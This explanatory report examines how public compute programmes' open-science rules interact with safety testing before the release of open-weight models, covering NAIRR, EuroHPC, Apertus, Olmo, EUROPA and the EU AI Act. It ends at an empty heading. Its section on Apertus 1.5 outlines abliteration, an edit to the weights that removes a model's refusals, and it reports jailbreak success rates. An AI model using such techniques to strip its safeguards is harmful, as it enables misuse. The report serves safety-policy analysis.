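# Open-science rules and safety testing before release for open-weight AI models trained on public compute

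## What are public compute, open weights and a testing gate?

In a public compute programme, a state or a public body gives users time on powerful computers free or below cost. Most users are university researchers, though small companies often qualify too, and the programmes commonly expect users to share what they produce. Some users train AI models, and they can share a finished model by putting it on the internet for anyone to download. Nobody can reverse that release. A testing gate would let a team publish its model only after someone had tested it for dangerous abilities or, under a stricter rule, only if it had passed.

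### Weights and degrees of openness

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

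Weights are also files. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which would fit on the disk of many laptops. Someone who has copied the files can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on new examples until its behaviour changes.

Developers can publish a model piece by piece. At a minimum, they can publish a paper that tells other researchers what the team did and how well it worked. Adding the training code lets others repeat the procedure, if they can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that code which relies on one organisation's private software libraries is largely unrunnable for everyone else. Adding the training data lets outsiders examine what the model learned from and check, for example, whether it included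 benchmark questions. Developers can also release the weights, the only component that gives others a working model.

A developer can take some of these steps and skip others. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 and a long technical paper but kept the training data private. Hosted access is a middle way, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send questions over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The developer can then watch for misuse, limit how much each customer asks and cut off accounts, none of which it can do with a copy on someone else's machine.

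An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples. A fully open model also comes with its training code and its training data, or at least a full account of the data. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, are fully open. The difference matters little to users who only want to run or alter a model, but a lot to scientists who want to know why it behaves as it does. It also matters for a testing gate, because a team that withholds the weights but publishes the code and data still gives a well-funded outsider the means to train nearly the same model.

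People who can download a model cannot always run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the hardware and skill to use it). They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including servers. By contrast, some small models that developers derived from DeepSeek's larger ones run on a personal computer. A public programme that trains small models may therefore give more people a model they can use than a company that releases a very large one does.

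### Why academics depend on public machines

Fine-tuning a large model costs more than running it, and training one from scratch costs far more still. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when they wrote, so that much memory would require about 41 chips, costing about $1 million. Few university departments can spend that on one project, and industry holds most of the computing resources for AI.

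Public machines fill part of the gap, but demand for them is outpacing supply. *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 National Academies study of American research computing, reports that the number of researchers who rely on such facilities and the price of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

Public compute programmes include the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members, buys supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany and allocates time on them through open calls. Some countries also run their own machines. Swiss universities trained Apertus, a fully open language model they released in September 2025,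 on Alps, a supercomputer at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano.

Unlike the other two, NAIRR owns no large computer. It matches researchers with computers, data and software that federal agencies and companies contribute. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible. The task force worked from June 2021 to April 2023, and its final report laid out a plan for building the resource in phases. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mandated a pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

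The pilot continued after President Trump repealed the Biden order behind it. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) describes the CREATE AI Act, a bill from a House Republican and a House Democrat that would establish NAIRR in law. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no later action as of early September. Four senators had introduced their own version in April.

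In September 2025, without waiting for Congress, NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money pays for an organisation to provide a single national portal, user support and training, and to coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computing. By the time of the award, according to Bruch, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The name may be changing too. Hoke (2026), in the University of California San Diego article *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, spells out the acronym as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", while NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still has the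 old name in its menu.

Most of these researchers' work would not concern a safety tester. The projects highlighted in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model that identifies crop pests, trained on more than 134 million captioned images, and another that helps doctors plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A team at Cornell University tested how well AI systems untie knots in a simulated rope. But the list also includes work on large language models. Researchers in Louisiana studied how an attacker could manipulate a coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code, and a group at Northeastern University is building a facility for examining the internal computations of large models. Any rule about testing has to identify the few models that might need it, and the usual first attempt is to measure how much computing was used to train them.

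### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token of training text. To make a prediction, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how to change each weight takes about four more. So training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

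A public programme can supply that much compute. NSF's list of partners in the NAIRR pilot includes a contribution of 100,000 hours of GPU time towards training a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) for scientific research. If the chips were H100s running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, those hours would supply about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well over what the 7-billion-parameter model needs. Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion training tokens, works out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 26 million hours on the same chips. The larger Apertus model, trained on a national machine, falls in between. Its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

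The word "active" in the formula matters for models that use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, and their weights receive no correction from it, so they add no compute. They still take up memory, because the next token may be routed to them.

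The two counts can differ widely. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much. DeepSeek v3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the computing to train.

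The estimate ignores the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. It also covers only the main training run, so failed runs and later rounds of fine-tuning need to be added separately. It is good enough for sorting models into rough sizes, and a computing centre can check it against its own logs of how many chips a team used and for how long.

### The five parts of a testing gate

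"Test it before release" is not yet a rule that anyone could follow. A testing gate has five parts, and a programme has to settle each of them:

1. Trigger: the measure that decides which models must go through the gate. Training compute is one candidate, and a score on a test of some worrying ability is another.
2. Tester: whoever carries out the tests, which could be the developers themselves, the computing centre, a government institute or an outside firm.
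3. Tests: what the tester does with the model. This can mean asking it dangerous questions and grading the answers. It can also mean a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which evaluators retrain the model towards harmful ability to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it.
4. Time limit: how long the tester has, and whether the team may publish if the tester runs late.
5. Consequence of failure: what happens to a model that does badly. The team might have to retrain it, open it only to vetted researchers, or keep the weights private for good.

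Suppose a programme sets its trigger at 10^24 FLOP and gives a government institute 30 days to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The 7-billion-parameter model above could be released immediately. A model the size of Apertus would wait up to a month, and the team would then publish it if the institute found nothing or did not finish. Without the time limit, a short-staffed institute could delay a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. If failing the test had no consequence, the gate would only require testing and reporting, which some people would prefer, and would not stop any release.

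A team on public compute could then find that one condition of its grant requires it to publish and another requires it to wait. Under a general open-science mandate, which requires results to be shared, the team can publish the paper and perhaps the code on time while the tester has the weights. Under a weight-release mandate, which requires the weights themselves, a model that passes the test is released late. If the model fails, the team cannot meet both conditions, and somebody has to have decided beforehand which one takes priority. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) does not settle this for NAIRR. It would have the programme's managers encourage users to make their software open-source, and it has no clause on testing models for safety.

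## What do public compute programmes require researchers to make open?

Public compute programmes use "open science" for three different duties: publishing findings (usually as a paper or report), sharing data and code, and publishing model weights. Only the duty to publish weights would conflict directly with a requirement for safety testing before release.

Most public compute comes with the first duty, and sometimes with part of the second. Only a few awards, all for building open models, include the third.

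| Programme and route | Findings | Data and code | Weights | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, open science | Required | Data, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Free |
| EuroHPC, private innovation by small companies | No duty | No duty | No duty | Free |
| US energy department, non-proprietary | Required | Government gets unlimited rights in technical data | No duty to publish, but the government's rights may cover them | Free |
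| US energy department, proprietary | No duty | No duty | No duty | Full cost |
| NAIRR pilot | Expected | Depends on the supplier and any grant | No general duty | Mostly free |
| NSF and Nvidia grant to Ai2 | Required | Required | Required | Grant |
| EU Large AI Grand Challenge (2024) | Required unless the winner releases the model | No duty | Required unless the winner publishes its findings | Free, plus a cash prize |
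| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Open-science principles apply | Architecture | Required | Free |

### EuroHPC's free and paid routes

The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, available on EUR-Lex, obliges most users to take "an open science approach to disseminating knowledge gained" on the machines. Because the duty applies to knowledge, a team that trains a model, publishes a paper on how it did so and keeps the weights private has arguably met it. For details, the regulation refers to the open-science article of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. That article covers scientific publications and research data. The regulation leaves EuroHPC's Governing Board to define the rules further.

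In practice the joint undertaking asks for little. Under EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation, including a company, can apply for free computing time to do research whose results will be openly accessible. Users agree to acknowledge the computer in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report. The report is due three months after the access period ends, according to the University of Stuttgart's guide for applicants. A programme could not rely on that report to catch a dangerous model before release, because a team could have put the weights online months earlier.

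Some users have no open-science duty. The regulation exempts small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation, and they can get computing time free. EuroHPC JU runs a separate call for these companies and other industrial applicants at its AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with AI-optimised machines and support staff. Companies pay market prices for commercial use, which is limited to 20% of the EU's time on each machine.

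A start-up can train a model on a public computer for free, then keep it secret or publish the weights immediately. If a rule requiring safety testing before release were part of the open-science conditions, it would not cover that start-up. To cover it, the programme would have to make testing a condition of using the computer.

Even then, EuroHPC's rules could not cover all the work run on its machines. The EU gets computing time in proportion to what it paid, up to 50% on the largest systems and 35% on mid-range ones. The countries that host the machines allocate the rest, so a team that EuroHPC refused, or that was unwilling to accept its conditions, could apply for national time on the same computer.

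EuroHPC has one condition that concerns the character of an AI model. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) limited access to the AI-optimised machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" models, systems and applications in line with EU values. Reviewers can apply this condition before training starts, but they cannot yet judge what the finished model will be able to do, and the regulation does not require anyone to check the model again after training.

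### American terms

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers at its national laboratories, and its charges depend on whether the user will publish the results. An outside user who signs the standard non-proprietary agreement pays nothing and agrees to make the results public. A user who wants to keep them private signs a proprietary agreement and pays the full cost of the machine time.

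The non-proprietary agreement also gives the government unlimited rights in the technical data that users first produce under it. The government may use, copy and disclose this data for any purpose, and let others do the same. Technical data here means recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, which probably includes a file of model weights, though the agreement's drafters were not thinking about language models. A lawyer could object that a model is software, which US procurement rules treat separately, but those rules define software mainly as sets of instructions, and weights are closer to a database that a program reads.

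If the rights do extend to weights, a federal tester with a copy could examine the model without the team's permission, and the government could publish it even if the team objected. But the clause would not let the government stop or delay the team's own release. A new clause giving an agency the power to do so would raise a constitutional question about free speech.

NAIRR's terms are harder to summarise because it has no large computer of its own. The pilot's main track supports open research, and users are supposed to publish what they learn. They also accept the terms of whoever supplies the resource, such as the energy department's user agreement for its machines or a company's conditions for its cloud credits. The pilot has no general requirement to release model weights, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model on NAIRR time and decides not to share it would probably not break any programme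 rule.

A recent American grant is very different because it pays for the models themselves. In August 2025 NSF and the chip company Nvidia committed about $150 million, roughly half each, to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the laboratory behind the OLMo models. Over five years Ai2 and several universities are to build fully open models for scientists, including their training data and code. NSF gave its share as a research infrastructure grant, so Ai2 could not deliver a paper in place of the weights. If one of the models failed a safety test, NSF would have to decide whether to accept something less open, such as hosted access for approved researchers.

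### Two European competitions

The EU has offered public computing time as a prize in two competitions for model developers. The second has a stricter release rule than the first and requires a much larger model.

The first was the Large AI Grand Challenge, which closed to applications in January 2024. Under the entry rules in AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*, each applicant had to be a single small or medium-sized company. The organisers offered up to four prizes, each of €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on either LUMI or Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *AI-BOOST Large AI Grand Challenge*. At roughly 10^14 operations a second per chip, 2 million GPU hours gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens.

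In return, winners had to either release their model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company and one of the four winners, released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model in September 2025.

The non-commercial condition would have done little to prevent misuse, because a criminal who had downloaded the weights could ignore it. The second option is more useful for safety, although the organisers probably included it to suit companies that wanted to sell their models. If a winner had found that its model could help someone build a weapon, it could have met its obligations by publishing a paper and keeping the weights private. The competition could therefore have added a testing gate without changing its release terms.

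The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched on 13 February 2026, removed that option. CINECA, the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, set out the main conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The model must have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design such as mixture of experts. It must comply with the EU AI Act and with open-science principles, which for this competition include open weights and an open architecture. The company leading each bid had to be established and controlled in the EU and have experience with models above 100 billion parameters. The single winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

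Other notices describe the openness condition more loosely. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) refers to "open models" that will be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, lists a commitment to "broad community access". Only CINECA's notice uses the words "open weights", but it is the most specific of the three and leaves little doubt about what the organisers want.

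None of these notices mentions a safety test before release. They also give no deadline for making the weights public, and no procedure for cases where the developer or the Commission decides that the model should not be released. The detailed rules are in a Guide for Applicants, which entrants had to read, and any such clause would have to be there or in the winner's own agreement. The advertised terms cover safety only through compliance with the AI Act, whose requirements depend heavily on how capable the model is and how much computing went into it.

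On 19 June 2026 the European Commission announced that the EUROPA consortium had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a company based in Milan, leads the consortium with two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, as partners. They will train a model covering all 24 official EU languages. Domyn (2026) called the computing award one of the largest the EU has ever made for AI.

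Domyn has promised more openness than the notices require. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters in June that EUROPA's model would be "fully open-source and reproducible" and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines for free (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). If Sharka keeps that promise, withholding the weights alone would be a weak precaution.

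The consortium now plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report from late October, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters. It was trained on Leonardo on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Neither the parameter count nor the 2.5% share is enough to work out the large model's training compute. Suppose EUROPA trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP if 30 billion of the 500 billion parameters are active for each token, and 4.5 × 10^25 if all of them are. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, so EUROPA could fall above or below that threshold with the same 500 billion parameters. A minimum parameter count is therefore a poor guide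 to which models need testing, though it is easy to put in a call for proposals.

The law behind future awards of this kind is vaguer than the competition's terms. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets EuroHPC give free computing time at its AI factories, and at the much larger AI gigafactories planned to follow them, to projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". The projects are chosen by open competition and must make their models widely available to European public authorities, researchers and businesses. The regulation does not define "open" in its list of new terms, and the paragraph on these projects includes no safety test.

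"Widely available" could mean a public download, or hosted access for any European university or company that asks. The word "open" makes the first reading more likely, but a later competition could plausibly use a staged release, in which approved users get the model while testers are still working on it. The firm commitment to open weights in 2026 came from the competition's organisers, who could write the next call differently without a new regulation.

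### Could a gate rest on the existing exceptions?

Open-science rules already allow researchers to keep some data closed. Horizon Europe's principle for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", and EuroHPC inherits it through the reference in its own regulation. TU Chemnitz, a German university, tells its researchers that a team can keep data closed if opening it would harm the team's justified interests or conflict with other requirements, such as the EU's competitive interests. The team must give its reasons in its data management plan, which records how a project will store and share its data.

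Model weights are results, but they may not count as research data, and the strict open-access duties apply only to publications and data. The OECD's summary of the Horizon Europe requirements also includes a duty to deposit research outputs, tools or instruments that others need to validate a paper's conclusions. If a paper reports that a model scores 80% on a test, readers would need the model to check the score, so under the OECD's description the weights might have to go into a repository. TU Chemnitz describes a lighter duty to provide information about such tools.

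Where a call adds an obligation on validation, the Horizon Europe grant agreement requires researchers to give digital or physical access to the results others need for checking, as far as the researchers' legitimate interests allow. A team could meet this obligation by letting a reviewer run the model on the team's own server. An ordinary Horizon Europe project may therefore face no conflict between open-science rules and safety testing before release, because the team can probably keep its weights private without invoking any exception.

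The definitions in the grant agreement's *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022) also matter for staged release. They distinguish dissemination, the public disclosure of results, from exploitation, which includes "creating and providing a service". Publishing weights is clearly dissemination. Hosted access looks more like exploitation, so a team that offered only that would still need a paper to meet its dissemination duty. That should not be difficult, since a paper rarely needs to contain anything dangerous.

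Horizon Europe also has a short waiting period that resembles a pre-release check. A partner that wants to disseminate results normally gives the other partners 15 days' notice. Any of them can object if it shows that disclosure would significantly harm its legitimate interests in the results, for example by jeopardising a patent. The first partner then has to protect those interests before going ahead. A fixed delay and a right of objection can therefore coexist with an open-science mandate. But only project partners can object, and only to protect their own interests, so an outside tester who thinks a model would help terrorists cannot use this clause to object to its release.

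The duty to disseminate is subject to security rules, and a Horizon Europe grant can mark a deliverable as sensitive, which keeps it from the public. But funders review security issues mainly when they assess a proposal, and they look for things such as classified information or research with an obvious military use. A proposal for a multilingual language model would raise few security concerns, and nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. A grant could mark the weights as sensitive from the start and allow that status to change after testing, but someone would have to draft that arrangement because the ordinary rule does not include it.

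The exceptions would therefore protect a team that wanted to wait for a test, but they would not make an unwilling team wait, because they permit secrecy and hardly ever require it. They are least useful under a mandate to release weights, where the conflict is sharpest. EUROPA's organisers count open weights among their open-science principles. Domyn could reasonably argue that those principles also include "as closed as necessary", but a funder that had specifically asked for open weights could reasonably reject that argument.

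EuroHPC's power to set conditions is a better legal basis for requiring safety tests. Its Governing Board defines the open-science rules, the special access conditions for AI machines and the terms for the EU's time at the gigafactories. The board could probably use those powers to require a test before release, including from companies that have no open-science duty. The energy department could do something similar by revising its user agreements. Either change would be simplest for new users, who could read the condition before applying. EUROPA already has its award, so unless its agreement contains a testing clause, the Commission would have to negotiate one with Domyn before the 2027 release.

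## What safety testing do open models trained on public machines face today?

Teams that publish models trained on public computers mostly decide for themselves how much safety testing to do. The EU's AI Act requires serious testing only for the largest models, and Apertus, probably the largest training run on a European public machine so far, is too small to qualify. In the United States, the government's new review of advanced models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models.

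### Apertus

The Swiss team relied on benchmarks and a round of manual checks for the first Apertus models in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), includes results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Team members also questioned the models by hand about weapons, medical disinformation and private individuals. They found things to improve but nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". They did not try to defend the models against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. They left that defence to whoever runs the model as a service.

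The team was stricter with Apertus 1.5. It came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the computing centre that hosts the Alps supercomputer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual review of every release candidate, with the power to block publication. Reviewers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The safety lead then made a recommendation, and the project decided whether to release.

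For scenarios with a malicious user, the reviewers also tested an "abliterated" copy of each candidate. Abliteration removes most of a model's refusals and takes little compute. When a chat model is about to refuse, the numbers passing through its layers shift in a characteristic direction. An engineer can find that direction by comparing these numbers on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights so that the shift no longer happens. The model keeps its knowledge but learns nothing new, so testing an abliterated copy is a milder check than a worst-case fine-tuning test.

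Testing without refusals made particular sense for Apertus because the team also publishes intermediate versions for anyone to download. On a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but mostly are not, the public 70-billion-parameter version from the first round of fine-tuning refused 2.9% of requests, while the finished model refused 67.6%.

Three outside organisations had early access to the models, including the abliterated copies. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested how useful the models were for hacking. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, looked at overall risk. Spiez Lab, the federal laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, examined weapons-related risks.

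In the team's weapons tests, the abliterated models wrote realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is available on the web. Orange reported that the models were of limited use for hacking, much less than other common open-weight models, and that their output was too unreliable to automate an attack. On requests connected with child sexual abuse, abliterated Apertus was no more compliant than abliterated models of the same size that people could already download.

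Several of these verdicts are about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A model with faults can still pass on that basis. In Serbian, for instance, the candidates did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice, but the team decided not to block them, partly because they did better than other commonly used open models.

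The review also had gaps. Its weapons scenario assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, so the team left out biological and nuclear weapons, which require equipment or materials that such a person would struggle to get. Xu and colleagues consider those tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. Spiez Lab may have looked at biology, but the technical report includes no results from the lab. The team did not test financial, legal or electoral advice, and it ran out of time for a benchmark on how people relate to chatbots. It also did not test tasks in which the model uses tools over several turns, which is how an AI agent would carry out a cyberattack.

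Outsiders cannot easily check the safety testing. The team keeps its manual test criteria private, because these could help an attacker, and provides the full review only on request. The technical report appeared in October, more than two months after the weights came out.

The Apertus process has most of the parts of a testing gate: a trigger (every release candidate), testers, tests and a possible consequence. It has no published time limit, but the schedule already included a wait, because fifteen organisations received the weights a month before release to check that the models ran properly on their systems. The process is voluntary, and the project that built Apertus also judged the results. A team with less interest in safety could use the same supercomputer and skip the tests, unless CSCS made testing a condition of access.

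### Olmo, EuroLLM and BLOOM

The Allen Institute for AI tests the safety of its models mainly with automated benchmarks. Its Olmo 3 models, from late 2025, have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and NSF is now paying the institute to build more models of this kind. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the safety tests in an appendix, while its main comparison with rival models covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat.

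In HarmBench tests by Xu and colleagues, 21% of attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, compared with 26.5% against the small Apertus 1.5 model and 1.6% against Qwen3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These figures apply only to finished chat models, but the Allen Institute also releases Olmo 3's base models and every intermediate checkpoint for download, including versions from before the stages that teach a model to refuse.

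EuroLLM, a family of models for the EU's official languages, was trained on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. In the model card for the 9-billion-parameter version, the developers warn that they have not aligned it with human preferences and that it may produce harmful content, which leaves testing to the user. *Apertus* includes HarmBench scores for EuroLLM and some other European models, but the Swiss team tested these models after they were already public. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time against EuroLLM 9B and 33.9% of the time against Minerva 7B, an Italian model trained on Leonardo. EuroLLM's score is less reassuring than it looks, because a user could abliterate the model (remove its tendency to refuse requests) as easily as the Swiss team abliterated Apertus.

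In July 2022 BigScience, an earlier collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The researchers measured some of its social biases. To prevent misuse, they relied on a licence that banned a list of harmful uses. Few developers at the time tested whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, and BLOOM was probably too weak for such tests to raise concern.

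### South Korea's national models

South Korea comes closest to combining state-supplied chips, open release and government safety testing. Its science ministry is running a competition to build a national foundation model and provides competitors with Nvidia chips. Teams have published the weights of models they built for it. By August 2026, the ministry had cut the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, dropping the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong benchmark results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A separate frontier AI programme, worth 4.7 trillion won, is due to start the following month.

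The South Korean government also has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and kept its test results private. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported in June that the institute now plans to publish them gradually. The institute tests major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones. It is unclear whether it tests the competition's models before their weights are released, or whether a bad result could delay a release.

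### What the EU AI Act requires

A European team's duties under the AI Act depend on what its model is for, how the team releases it and how much computing went into it.

The Act does not apply to models that a team develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. For example, a doctoral student who trains a model to study how networks learn, and shares it with colleagues for that purpose, does not have to test it under the Act. But a team that publishes its weights online under a licence allowing any use will struggle to claim that research is the only purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, uploading a model to a public repository is one way of placing it on the market. The Act's definition also requires a commercial activity, so a university could still argue that giving weights away does not qualify. That argument is weaker if the university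 advertises the model to businesses.

The next question is whether the model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The 7-billion-parameter example at the start of this report, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall just below the compute threshold, while BLOOM, at about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would be above it.

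Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public, and if the licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the model. A non-commercial licence, which the EU's 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge accepted, would not qualify. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, but neither requires a safety test.

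The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

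Those duties include the only safety tests that the Act requires of general-purpose models. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Act's preamble, evaluation should happen before the model first goes on the market.

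A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and release the model only if it meets them. They must normally use independent evaluators, but the code allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium, signed the code in 2025.

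Even at this level, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so they decide for themselves whether it passes. The Commission can investigate, demand changes or restrict the model's availability, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but the proposal did not change these dates. EUROPA is due in 2027, so the Commission will be able to enforce the duties when the model is released.

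### Will EUROPA have to be tested?

The formula for training compute gives the following results. EUROPA has not announced how many tokens it will use, so the 15 trillion in the last two rows is an assumption based on Apertus's token count.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
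| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | About 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 400-billion-parameter dense model | 400 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 40 billion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The Apertus team's own estimate for its 2025 model, 6.74 × 10^24, is about 7% higher than the formula's. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the further training that turned the old model into Apertus 1.5 counts toward it. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 or 7 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25. CSCS has said that the project plans regular updates, and one of them could bring Apertus into the strict regime without any increase in size.

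EUROPA would cross the threshold with 15 trillion training tokens only if it had more than about 111 billion active parameters, which would be unusually many for a mixture of experts with 400 or 500 billion in total. With 40 billion active parameters, it would need about 42 trillion tokens. Since the competition asked for a modular design, EUROPA will more likely than not stay below the threshold. However, Marchandon reported that Domyn aims to build one of the most advanced systems available, which would favour a longer training run and could raise the compute total. The total could also rise because the Commission's guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

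If EUROPA does stay below the threshold, Europe's flagship public model will not have to undergo a safety test unless the Commission designates it or its award agreement requires one. Yet it could be far more capable than Apertus while using less compute. Mixture-of-experts models tend to get more ability out of each operation, and better data and training methods also help. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, while Apertus 70B scored 0.3%. Olmo's main training run used about a sixth as much compute as Apertus's. Part of the gap in scores is due to Olmo's additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which Apertus lacked. Even so, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have examined the model that scored lower first.

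### The American review

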